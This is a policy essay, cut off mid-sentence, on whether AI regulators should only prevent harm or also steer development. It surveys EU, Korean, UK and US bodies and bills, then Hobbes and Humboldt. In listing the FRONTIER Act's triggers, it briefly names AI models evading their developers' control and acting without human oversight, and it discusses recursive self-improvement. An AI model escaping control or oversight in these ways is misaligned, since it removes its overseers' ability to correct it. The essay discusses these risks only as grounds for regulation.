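# Should AI safety regulators only guard against harm, or also direct how AI develops?

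## What separates guarding against harm from directing a technology?

An AI safety regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, which it uses to keep their products from hurting people. Legislators are still arguing over what such a body should do. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Many of those bills concern particular harms, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. A more general disagreement is whether the regulator should prevent certain harms and otherwise leave developers alone, or also have a say in which kinds of AI they build, how fast and for what purpose.

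A **safeguard mandate** is a legal task limited to preventing or reducing harms that the law names. A **directive mandate** includes choosing which lines of technology advance, how fast or for what purpose. A body with a directive mandate can also police harms, so the dispute is mostly about whether regulators should direct technology as well as police its harms.

The economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produces it, can justify either mandate. A company that sells a dangerous product may take too little care because it does not bear the whole cost of an accident, which gives the state a reason to impose safeguards. Companies may also invest too little in widely useful inventions because they do not collect the whole benefit, and this gives the state a reason to steer development.

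### The scale of powers

The table lists seven powers that a state can hold over a technology, with an example of each from outside AI. Five come from the 2005 version of the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993). The sum for pathogen research comes from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

| Power | What the state may do | Example outside AI |
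| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure duties | Make developers report what they are doing or what has gone wrong. | Anyone working with genetically modified organisms in Norway must report an accident to the supervisory authority at once. |
| Safety standards | Set conditions that a product or its maker must meet. | Norwegian laboratories must take measures against the escape of modified organisms. |
| Approval or stop orders | Withhold permission, or halt work under way. | Releasing a modified organism in Norway generally needs approval, and inspectors can stop work that proves risky. |
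| Control of pace | Decide how quickly development or release goes ahead. | Norwegian releases proceed step by step as a general rule, with field tests before sale. |
| Bans on a kind of system | Forbid a whole category. | Norway prohibits the cloning of vertebrates and crustaceans, with exemptions for some research and medicine. |
| Support for chosen lines of work | Pay for one line of research, or favour it in some other way. | The UK has promised £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. |
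| Public development | Build the technology itself. | The US government developed the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project. |

The order roughly reflects how far the state goes in choosing the technology, rather than how much it compels people. A grant is therefore further along the scale than a ban, even though it compels nobody.

### One company under each power

Suppose a company plans to build an AI model that designs proteins. Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, see enormous potential for such models in medicine and materials science, but also a growing potential for harm. They find almost no safeguards on the tools now in use, so most users, honest or not, can run them without any check. How dangerous the company's model would be depends partly on things the company doesn't control. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares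 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own and a higher risk when the user also has access to DNA synthesis. They also note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish.

A disclosure duty lets a company build what it chooses but requires it to report on what it builds. For example, a US executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results for any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Trump administration has since repealed the order (LawAI).

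Safety standards affect the product itself. Yassif and colleagues have an early version of software that checks which protein a user wants to target before the model designs anything to bind to it, and a regulator could make such software compulsory. Recognising a known target is easier than judging a design that resembles nothing in nature. Another standard could govern who can use the model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four risk levels and would leave only the lowest fully open. Above that level, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with lighter checks for those who use the model through the company's servers than for those who download it.

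The European Union already requires some developers to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that this duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are roughly the **frontier models**, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their makers are called frontier developers. The rule would probably not cover a specialised protein-design model.

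An approval power lets the regulator keep the model off the market until the company has satisfied its requirements, whereas a stop order lets it step in later, which may be too late in this company's case. Carter and Butchello warn that if a developer publishes its code, training data and weights (the numbers the model acquires in training), some version will probably remain available for good, and the developer cannot take it back. A regulator worried about open release therefore has to act before the release happens.

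Pace is hard to control in this case. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), a paper on this kind of model, treats limits on computing power, the obvious tool, as ineffective because the models are small, and counts this among the main regulatory difficulties. The regulator would do better to borrow from the Norwegian law and require release in stages. A few vetted laboratories could use the model first, then a wider group through the company's servers, and downloads would come last, if at all.

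The regulator might ban training on one category of data, such as detailed data on human pathogens, and the company could still train on everything else. Current proposals are milder. Yassif describes growing support among health-security experts for managed access to such data, which would let approved researchers use it.

Public support changes a company's prospects without ordering it to do anything. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by up to £300 million in public money and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). This gives a protein-design company a new reason to work on defences against disease rather than, say, enzymes for detergents.

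Finally, the state could build its own protein designer and set its purpose directly. The company would then face a public competitor, or perhaps a partner. The US Genesis Mission goes some way in this direction. Mondaq's *A national AI platform takes shape* describes a plan for the Department of Energy to pool federal supercomputers and data on one AI platform for science, which the White House likens to the Manhattan Project.

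### Two tests

Knowing which power a regulator holds does not settle which mandate it is exercising. Two tests help.

- **The aim test.** Does the power serve to prevent a named harm, or to bring about an outcome that the state prefers?
- **The path test.** Does the power close one path and leave developers to choose among the others, or does it select the path?

By both tests, a rule that makes the company screen requests for dangerous targets is a safeguard, and a state programme to make the country a leader in industrial enzymes is direction. Official writing often doesn't distinguish between the two. The US government's AI advisory committee, NAIAC (2023), wrote that regulation can help technology achieve beneficial outcomes, and gave both guardrails and incentives for certain behaviours as examples.

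The tests can also conflict, most clearly in Norway's law. As a safeguard, the law allows the release of a genetically modified organism only where there is no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment. It also requires the authorities to give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board set out one reading under which a lack of benefit alone could be enough to reject an application. FNI's *Competing knowledge claims and GMO assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* (2007) found that the clauses on social utility and sustainable development give Norwegian authorities more room to refuse than the EU's procedures do. In 2023 a committee reporting to the Norwegian government unanimously backed assessing social benefit, but its members disagreed on how future rules should apply such considerations.

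So a refusal can be a way to direct a technology, even though it looks like a simple safeguard. Under a law like Norway's, a regulator might refuse the protein company's model because it judges that society doesn't need it, even if the company passes every safety check.

The British lab shows the reverse combination. It aims to protect against biological threats by choosing which technologies to advance, so it could be described as both guarding against harm and directing technology. LawAI recommends this general approach of strengthening defences, where possible, instead of restricting what attackers can obtain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that the UK may need to help society cope with widespread access to biological design tools, as well as limit who can use the riskiest ones.

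### Why the border is disputed

Any safety rule changes relative costs, and so changes what companies build. Take the lighter user checks that Carter and Butchello propose for models on a company's own servers. If a regulator made that scheme law, more companies would host their models and fewer would publish them. The rule's aim would be to prevent misuse, but it would also tilt the field away from open models, and a university group with no money for servers would feel it most. (The two authors want funders to help with the cost.)

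Regulations can have side effects far removed from their original purpose. LawAI suggests that American limits on chip sales may have pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek towards more efficient algorithms, which was not their aim. Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that developers learn to design systems around regulatory categories, so the categories shape the technology. His working paper relies on complex systems theory and does not measure how strong the effect is.

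Guarding against harm differs from directing a technology, even if every regulator influences how technology develops. Suppose the company found a way to make its model useless for harmful designs without screening anybody. A regulator with a safeguard mandate would have no grounds to object, but one with a directive mandate might still object because it would rather see the company work on vaccines. The two regulators could disagree here even if their rules had been identical until then.

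This depends on how precisely the law defines the harm. If a statute refers only to "harm to society", an official can present almost any preference as preventing harm. LawAI urges legislators to decide what they want to achieve before deciding how to regulate, and the aim test cannot work unless they do.

A pause can serve either aim. Chan and colleagues recount that in December 2024 scientists called for a moratorium on research into mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural biological molecules. The moratorium would last until researchers understand the risks better and proper safeguards are in place, so both its purpose and the condition for ending it concern safety. A government could also hold back the protein model for a year to let a domestic rival catch up. For the company, that year would be no different from a safety pause of the same length. We can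 tell such pauses apart by looking at what would end them.

### Regulators, evaluators, promoters and funders

Public bodies that deal with AI also differ in whether they can give orders. A **regulator** can legally bind a company, while an **evaluator** tests models and reports its findings but cannot order a developer to change anything. Britain's AI Security Institute does this kind of testing. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating cutting-edge AI.

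A **promoter** tries to make an industry grow. The British Sovereign AI Fund does this through a procurement programme for domestic start-ups, and its remit now extends to robotics and advanced manufacturing. A **research funder** pays for work it selects and can attach conditions. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. The protein company could turn down that offer, unlike an order, and carry on as before, though it would have less freedom to refuse if it could not afford to run its model without the money.

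Combining these jobs raises the worry of **regulatory capture**, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. LawAI cites Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. A **dual mandate**, which requires one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, gives the industry another way to influence its regulator. An official who delays the protein model for safety reasons would also hurt the growth her agency has to deliver. A directive mandate need not create this conflict, since an agency could direct AI towards slower or narrower development without any duty to help the industry expand.

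Whether anyone should steer AI is therefore a separate question from whether the safety regulator should. A commentary in The Edge Singapore argues that people who think of the state only as a regulator overlook its influence over the direction of innovation. Someone who agrees can still want a funder or a public laboratory to do the steering. In Verdict's *Faculty CEO makes a business case for nuance in regulating AI*, the head of the AI company Faculty says that regulators themselves should see their role as speeding the adoption of safe, narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. His company has an interest in that answer. The British government seems to prefer separate bodies, and Reid describes its strategy as forming institutions outside existing departments to research, monitor and harness different aspects of AI.

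The protein company raises two questions. The first is whether public money should draw it towards vaccines and away from detergents, and the second is whether the office that rules on its licence should hand out that money. People who think nobody should steer a technology would answer no to both.

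## What can AI oversight bodies do now, and what is proposed?

Few public bodies could stop the protein company. As of December 2026, most bodies that oversee AI can ask developers for information or test their models by agreement. The table places the main bodies and laws on the scale of powers. Only the European and South Korean entries include a power to order a company to stop an activity.

| Body or law | Powers over developers | Promotion or funding of AI |
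| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Disclosure duties, safety standards, stop orders | Helps companies and public services take up AI |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Disclosure duties, safety standards, orders to stop a violation | Supports research, training data and data centres |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests models by agreement | Funds safety research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; tests models by agreement | Defends US developers against foreign rules |
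| California's SB 53 | Disclosure duties | Plans for a public computing cluster |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for outside verifiers and auditors, as introduced | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure duties, from January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | None reported | Reportedly has to help keep the US ahead |
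| White House accord of September 2026 | None; voluntary promises | None |

### Europe, South Korea and Britain

The EU AI Office comes closest to what most people mean by a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it has been able to fine developers that break them since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.

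None of this gives the office a say in how quickly a company trains its next model, or for what purpose. Its other work comes closer to directing AI development. The Commission set up the office in 2024 with units for robotics and innovation policy as well as safety and compliance, and wanted it to help European companies and public services adopt AI. The office therefore enforces safeguards and also helps choose what Europe supports, though under different legal powers.

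South Korea gives both jobs to one ministry. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has the science ministry draw up a national AI plan every three years and support research, training data and data centres. The ministry also enforces the Act's safety duties. For example, companies must tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must manage the risks. The minister can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a big developer. On paper this is close to a dual mandate, but weighted heavily toward promotion.

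Britain's AI Security Institute oversees AI only by evaluating it, and it needs developers' agreement to run the tests. But it also gives grants for research into keeping advanced AI under human control, so it does support a chosen line of work.

### Washington and the American states

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a weaker legal basis. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it in June 2025. A later secretary could presumably close it just as easily. Lutnick also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which fits awkwardly with its job of testing those companies' models for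 dangers.

The draft that FedScoop describes came from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, but the standards it developed would still be voluntary.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary review. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. This is consistent with the legislative framework the White House published in March. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework opposes a new federal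 body with broad rulemaking power over AI and would leave the work to existing agencies and industry-led standards.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as largely voluntary. A company could drop out without breaking the law.

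The White House Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify. Its reported charter combines keeping the American lead in AI with planning for threats from it, which gives the force some reason to form a view on how AI should develop as well as on what could go wrong. Its report is due within 120 days. But the force advises the president and doesn't regulate anyone, and nothing reported about its charter lets it give orders to developers.

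Binding American rules on frontier models therefore come from the states. Tam gives the timetable in *United States*. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made large developers publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. The RAISE Act in New York follows in January 2027, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit by an independent auditor. Mondaq notes that Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Connecticut's rules are narrower, covering internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

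SB 53 is a transparency law, but it also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. By the previous section's aim test, this counts as directing how AI develops.

Two other Californian bills concern those who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and would give certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency. Both are meant to make outside checks trustworthy, and neither, in this form, would give officials a say in what developers build.

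CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while the modest ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. This helps explain why the state laws look alike. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Officials may learn through these duties that a model is dangerous, but the duties don't by themselves let anyone hold it back.

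### Who could stop a model under the proposals?

Most of the federal proposals would fill that gap. They differ mainly in what an official would have to show first.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what finding | Pace or purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA-style standards body | The body, once its test becomes compulsory | The model has not passed | Could coordinate a slowdown |
| FAA-style testing regime | The federal government | Testing shows the model to be unsafe | None in June 2026; a possible waiting period in November |
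| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, through its evaluations | None | None that could hold back a release |
| AI Regulatory Commission | The commission, by emergency order | An imminent or catastrophic threat | None |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Congress, through a ban | The model can improve itself and federal guardrails are missing | Holds back one kind of system |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | No clause on pace; orders can single out particular uses |
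| FRONTIER Act as revised | No reported change | No reported change | Audits of self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | None announced |

The first of these comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a **self-regulatory organisation**, which is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that companies pay most of the costs and that the board include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model. At first, companies would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had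 been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the American market, wherever they came from and whether or not their weights were open.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that AI moves very fast and legislation very slowly. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he proposes compulsory third-party testing for every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that proved unsafe. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he thinks even more aggressive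 regulation may become necessary if the threat grows.

Hassabis and Amodei would both require approval before a finished model reaches customers. Hassabis would let one body write and grade the test, whereas Amodei would have outside testers examine the model and the government decide whether to approve it. Hassabis's requirement applies only to deployment, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers would apparently not need to pass the test, although much of the current worry is about models that help to build their successors.

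Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than its chief executive's essays. In October the company circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI objects that the draft would have stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is much harder for an official to show than a failed test. Bullock wants to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports. This seems fair, but it is a better way to assess Anthropic than to decide whether an FAA for AI is a good idea.

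OpenAI also wants national rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint that the company published in June, under which CAISI would evaluate frontier models with or without the developers' consent but could not block a release. Bad results could still embarrass a company into delaying its model, or prompt another agency to act if it had the power.

At the other extreme, Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves. Under the framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Many of the conditions have little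 to do with the safety of a particular model. For example, boards would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The framework doesn't yet define an AI company, so it's unclear whether the protein designers would need a charter.

### Emergency powers

An approval power puts the burden on the developer, who must pass a test, while emergency powers put it on the government. Most of the drafting in Congress has focused on emergency powers.

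The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed example. Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Trahan among the sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

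The bill defines the harm tightly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
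- The model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A Secretary couldn't use this power against a model for putting people out of work or flooding the internet with rubbish. The power also wouldn't apply to the protein company, because the Act covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

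The bill defines the timing of a risk more loosely than the harm. It describes an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a risk is a chance of disaster, and that chance can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could therefore argue that any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing such an incident qualifies now. A court might well reject that reading, because the word "imminent" would then add almost nothing, but the drafters could settle the question with one sentence.

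The procedure would limit the Secretary more firmly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh one. Each order would have to set out the conditions for lifting it. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to the federal courts in Washington. These limits would make it difficult to use emergency orders to restrain an industry for long. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed, even if she still disliked the model.

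Outside checkers would supply much of the evidence. The bill would require the biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed verification organisation with continuing access to their records. If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. According to Trahan's summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through the bill's emergency section.

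The SAFE AI Act would grant a similar power. Its sponsors are Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and they released an outline on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, along with targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement doesn't name the official who would hold that authority. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same short name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing of models.)

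A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the trigger as systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would limit the department to responding to disasters rather than preventing them.

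In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) favors a new agency. He sketches a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license AI companies, and doubts that Congress has the constitutional power to make it independent of the president. His sixteen notes don't address the pace or purpose of AI, but he calls them preliminary and tentative, so the omission may not be significant.

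### Clauses about pace and purpose

Several other proposals do include control over the pace of AI development. Hassabis briefly suggests, as an escalation of his framework, that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation were serious enough. He doesn't say who would decide that, on what evidence, or what would end the slowdown. This power is much more open-ended than the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders, and the companies being slowed would pay for most of the body that holds it. Rivals that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking competition law. Hassabis's essay doesn't address that risk, though a statute could.

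Amodei's version is more specific. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation that, as Common Dreams describes it, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. When AI systems build better AI systems in this way, with little human involvement, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement. Unlike a stop order, a wait of this kind would apply even if nobody had found that a particular model was dangerous.

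In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has recommended letting the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. The plan would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and require independent evaluators to oversee every major AI company continuously. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan and calls it much stronger than anything he has seen from a government. None of the plan is law, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

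Representative Ro Khanna, who wants an independent agency for AI, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. The act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. Company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. Khanna also co-sponsored the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence outright.

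Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would regulate recursive self-improvement more lightly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for it. Officials would learn how fast a company was automating its own research, but these requirements alone wouldn't let them slow it down. The revision would also expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original bill would have blocked states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It mainly targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the revision, California could presumably keep its computing cap.

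The proposals covered here hardly address what AI should be developed for, and none would let a regulator tell a company to work on vaccines rather than advertising. Two passages, both in texts that look like ordinary safeguards, could still bring purpose into regulation indirectly.

The first is the standard in the FRONTIER Act. Verification organisations would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that standard, someone has to decide what the benefits are and how much they count. A model that speeds up medical research could carry more risk than one that writes marketing copy and still be acceptable. Norway's gene technology law raises a similar question about social benefit, but under the American bill private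 organisations would be the first to answer it. The benefit test doesn't govern the Secretary's emergency orders, which depend on the finding of imminent risk. Those orders can single out particular purposes or uses of a model, but only to deal with that risk.

The second is in Hassabis's list of good practice, which would have the tests look for human-readable output that lets people follow a model's reasoning. The aim is safety, but a designer who found a more efficient way for a model to reason, in internal code that nobody can read, might have to give it up. A standards body could therefore favour one line of research over another without saying that it was directing how AI develops.

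### Where Congress stands

As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals is law, and Congress hasn't settled on which to pursue. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes. Bills from the old Congress lapse then, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced in one version or the other. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a summary of her version, with the full text still to come. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

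The Associated Press finds no clear consensus on the core ideas, chiefly federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. Members disagree about whether federal law should override state rules, which is the biggest difference between Trahan and Obernolte's original bill and Trahan's revision. They also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

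The larger obstacle is the president, who has objected to anything that might hold the industry back. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and around 30 in the House. Wiblin expects that winning that many Republicans would require weakening the bill until it wasn't especially useful. He sees better prospects for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and kill switches, or for attaching AI provisions to larger bills that Congress has to pass.

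## How far does a state's duty of security reach in political philosophy?

The FRONTIER Act would limit emergency orders to catastrophic risks. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a state should accept a limit like that. In part, they disagree about what "security" means.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes makes the sovereign responsible for the people's safety, which he defines unusually broadly. It covers the contentments of life that people gain by lawful work without endangering the commonwealth, as well as "a bare preservation". A sovereign who kept everyone alive but destitute would therefore be neglecting their safety.

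Hobbes does limit how the sovereign pursues this. People acquire the contentments for themselves, and the sovereign attends to individuals only by protecting them from injuries they complain of. Otherwise he works through public instruction and general laws, which Hobbes compares to hedges that keep travellers on the road without stopping them. But in the same chapter Hobbes wants laws to encourage navigation, farming, fishing and manufacture, so that nobody fit to work has an excuse for idleness. On the scale of powers, that is support for chosen lines of work. If a statute required an AI regulator to protect safety in Hobbes's sense, it would be hard to name anything the regulator couldn't do.

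### Humboldt's two kinds of welfare

Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted a far smaller state. In 1791, he resigned from the Prussian civil service. According to *Raico on Wilhelm von Humboldt*, his friend Karl von Dalberg, who favoured the enlightened paternalism of the German states, then pressed him to write down his own views. The censors disliked the result, and the whole book came out only in 1852, after Humboldt's death. It was translated into English in 1854 as *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, and a modern edition is titled *The Limits of State Action*.

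Humboldt distinguishes two things a state can do for its citizens. **Negative welfare** is security, meaning protection against foreign enemies and against fellow citizens who violate one's rights. **Positive welfare** is everything else that would make people better off, in which Humboldt includes poor relief, the encouragement of farming, industry and trade, and measures against natural disasters. He thinks the state should not pursue positive welfare at all.

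The inclusion of natural disasters is surprising, because for Humboldt it matters more whether something violates rights than how many people it kills. A flood violates nobody's rights, even if it kills more people than a murderer does. By the same reasoning, his state could defend its citizens against a virus somebody released, but not against one that evolved naturally. This distinction would be hard to apply at a laboratory like Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, since the same vaccine might work against both viruses.

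Humboldt begins from the view that people's highest purpose is to develop their powers as fully as possible, which requires freedom and a variety of situations. He argues that state care damages both. People who live under the same official guidance become more alike, and so does their work. He suspects that governments like this uniformity because they want tranquillity above all.

Humboldt also argues that state care weakens self-reliance. People who expect guidance stop looking for their own solutions and feel less responsible for their neighbours, whom they leave to the state. He thinks that even rewards and official advice have this effect. A good teacher sets out all the possible solutions and lets the pupil choose, whereas a government picks one and recommends it. He would presumably object to a state prize for one approach to AI, even though nobody would have to compete for it.

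Humboldt argues briefly that the state can't fit its measures to individual cases. It has to act on many different people at once, so its measures harm those whom they don't fit. (Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi later made related arguments about knowledge scattered among many people.) Humboldt writes at more length about bureaucracy. In his account, every welfare measure needs officials, whose mistakes call for new measures and so for more officials. The officials gradually come to care more about the forms than about the purpose.

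Humboldt argues that the state should not offer prizes or loans, even though any private person may. A private patron's influence is limited because competitors appear, fortunes run out and patrons die, and none of this happens to the state. The state also has more influence to begin with, and it acts on general ideas that often turn out wrong, while a private patron lives among the people affected.

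These arguments are strongest if you share Humboldt's view of what life is for. He concedes that many branches of science grew chiefly because of political institutions, since only the state could attempt large enough experiments. But he replies that more knowledge doesn't necessarily ennoble the mind, and that when it does, the benefit goes mainly to people connected with the government. That reply would not satisfy someone who needs a vaccine. Humboldt also believes that people work better when they enjoy the work for its own sake, but he doesn't compare industries with and without state help, and admits that he lacks the technical knowledge to do so.

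### When Humboldt's state may act early

Humboldt defines security as "the assurance of legal freedom". Citizens are secure when they can enjoy their rights of person and property without others encroaching on them. A loss alone doesn't make anyone insecure. For example, a translator who loses her customers to an AI system is worse off, but nobody has taken anything that belonged to her.

His chapter on police laws deals with prevention. In his usage these laws restrict actions that violate no rights in themselves but might lead to a violation. Humboldt sets several conditions for them:

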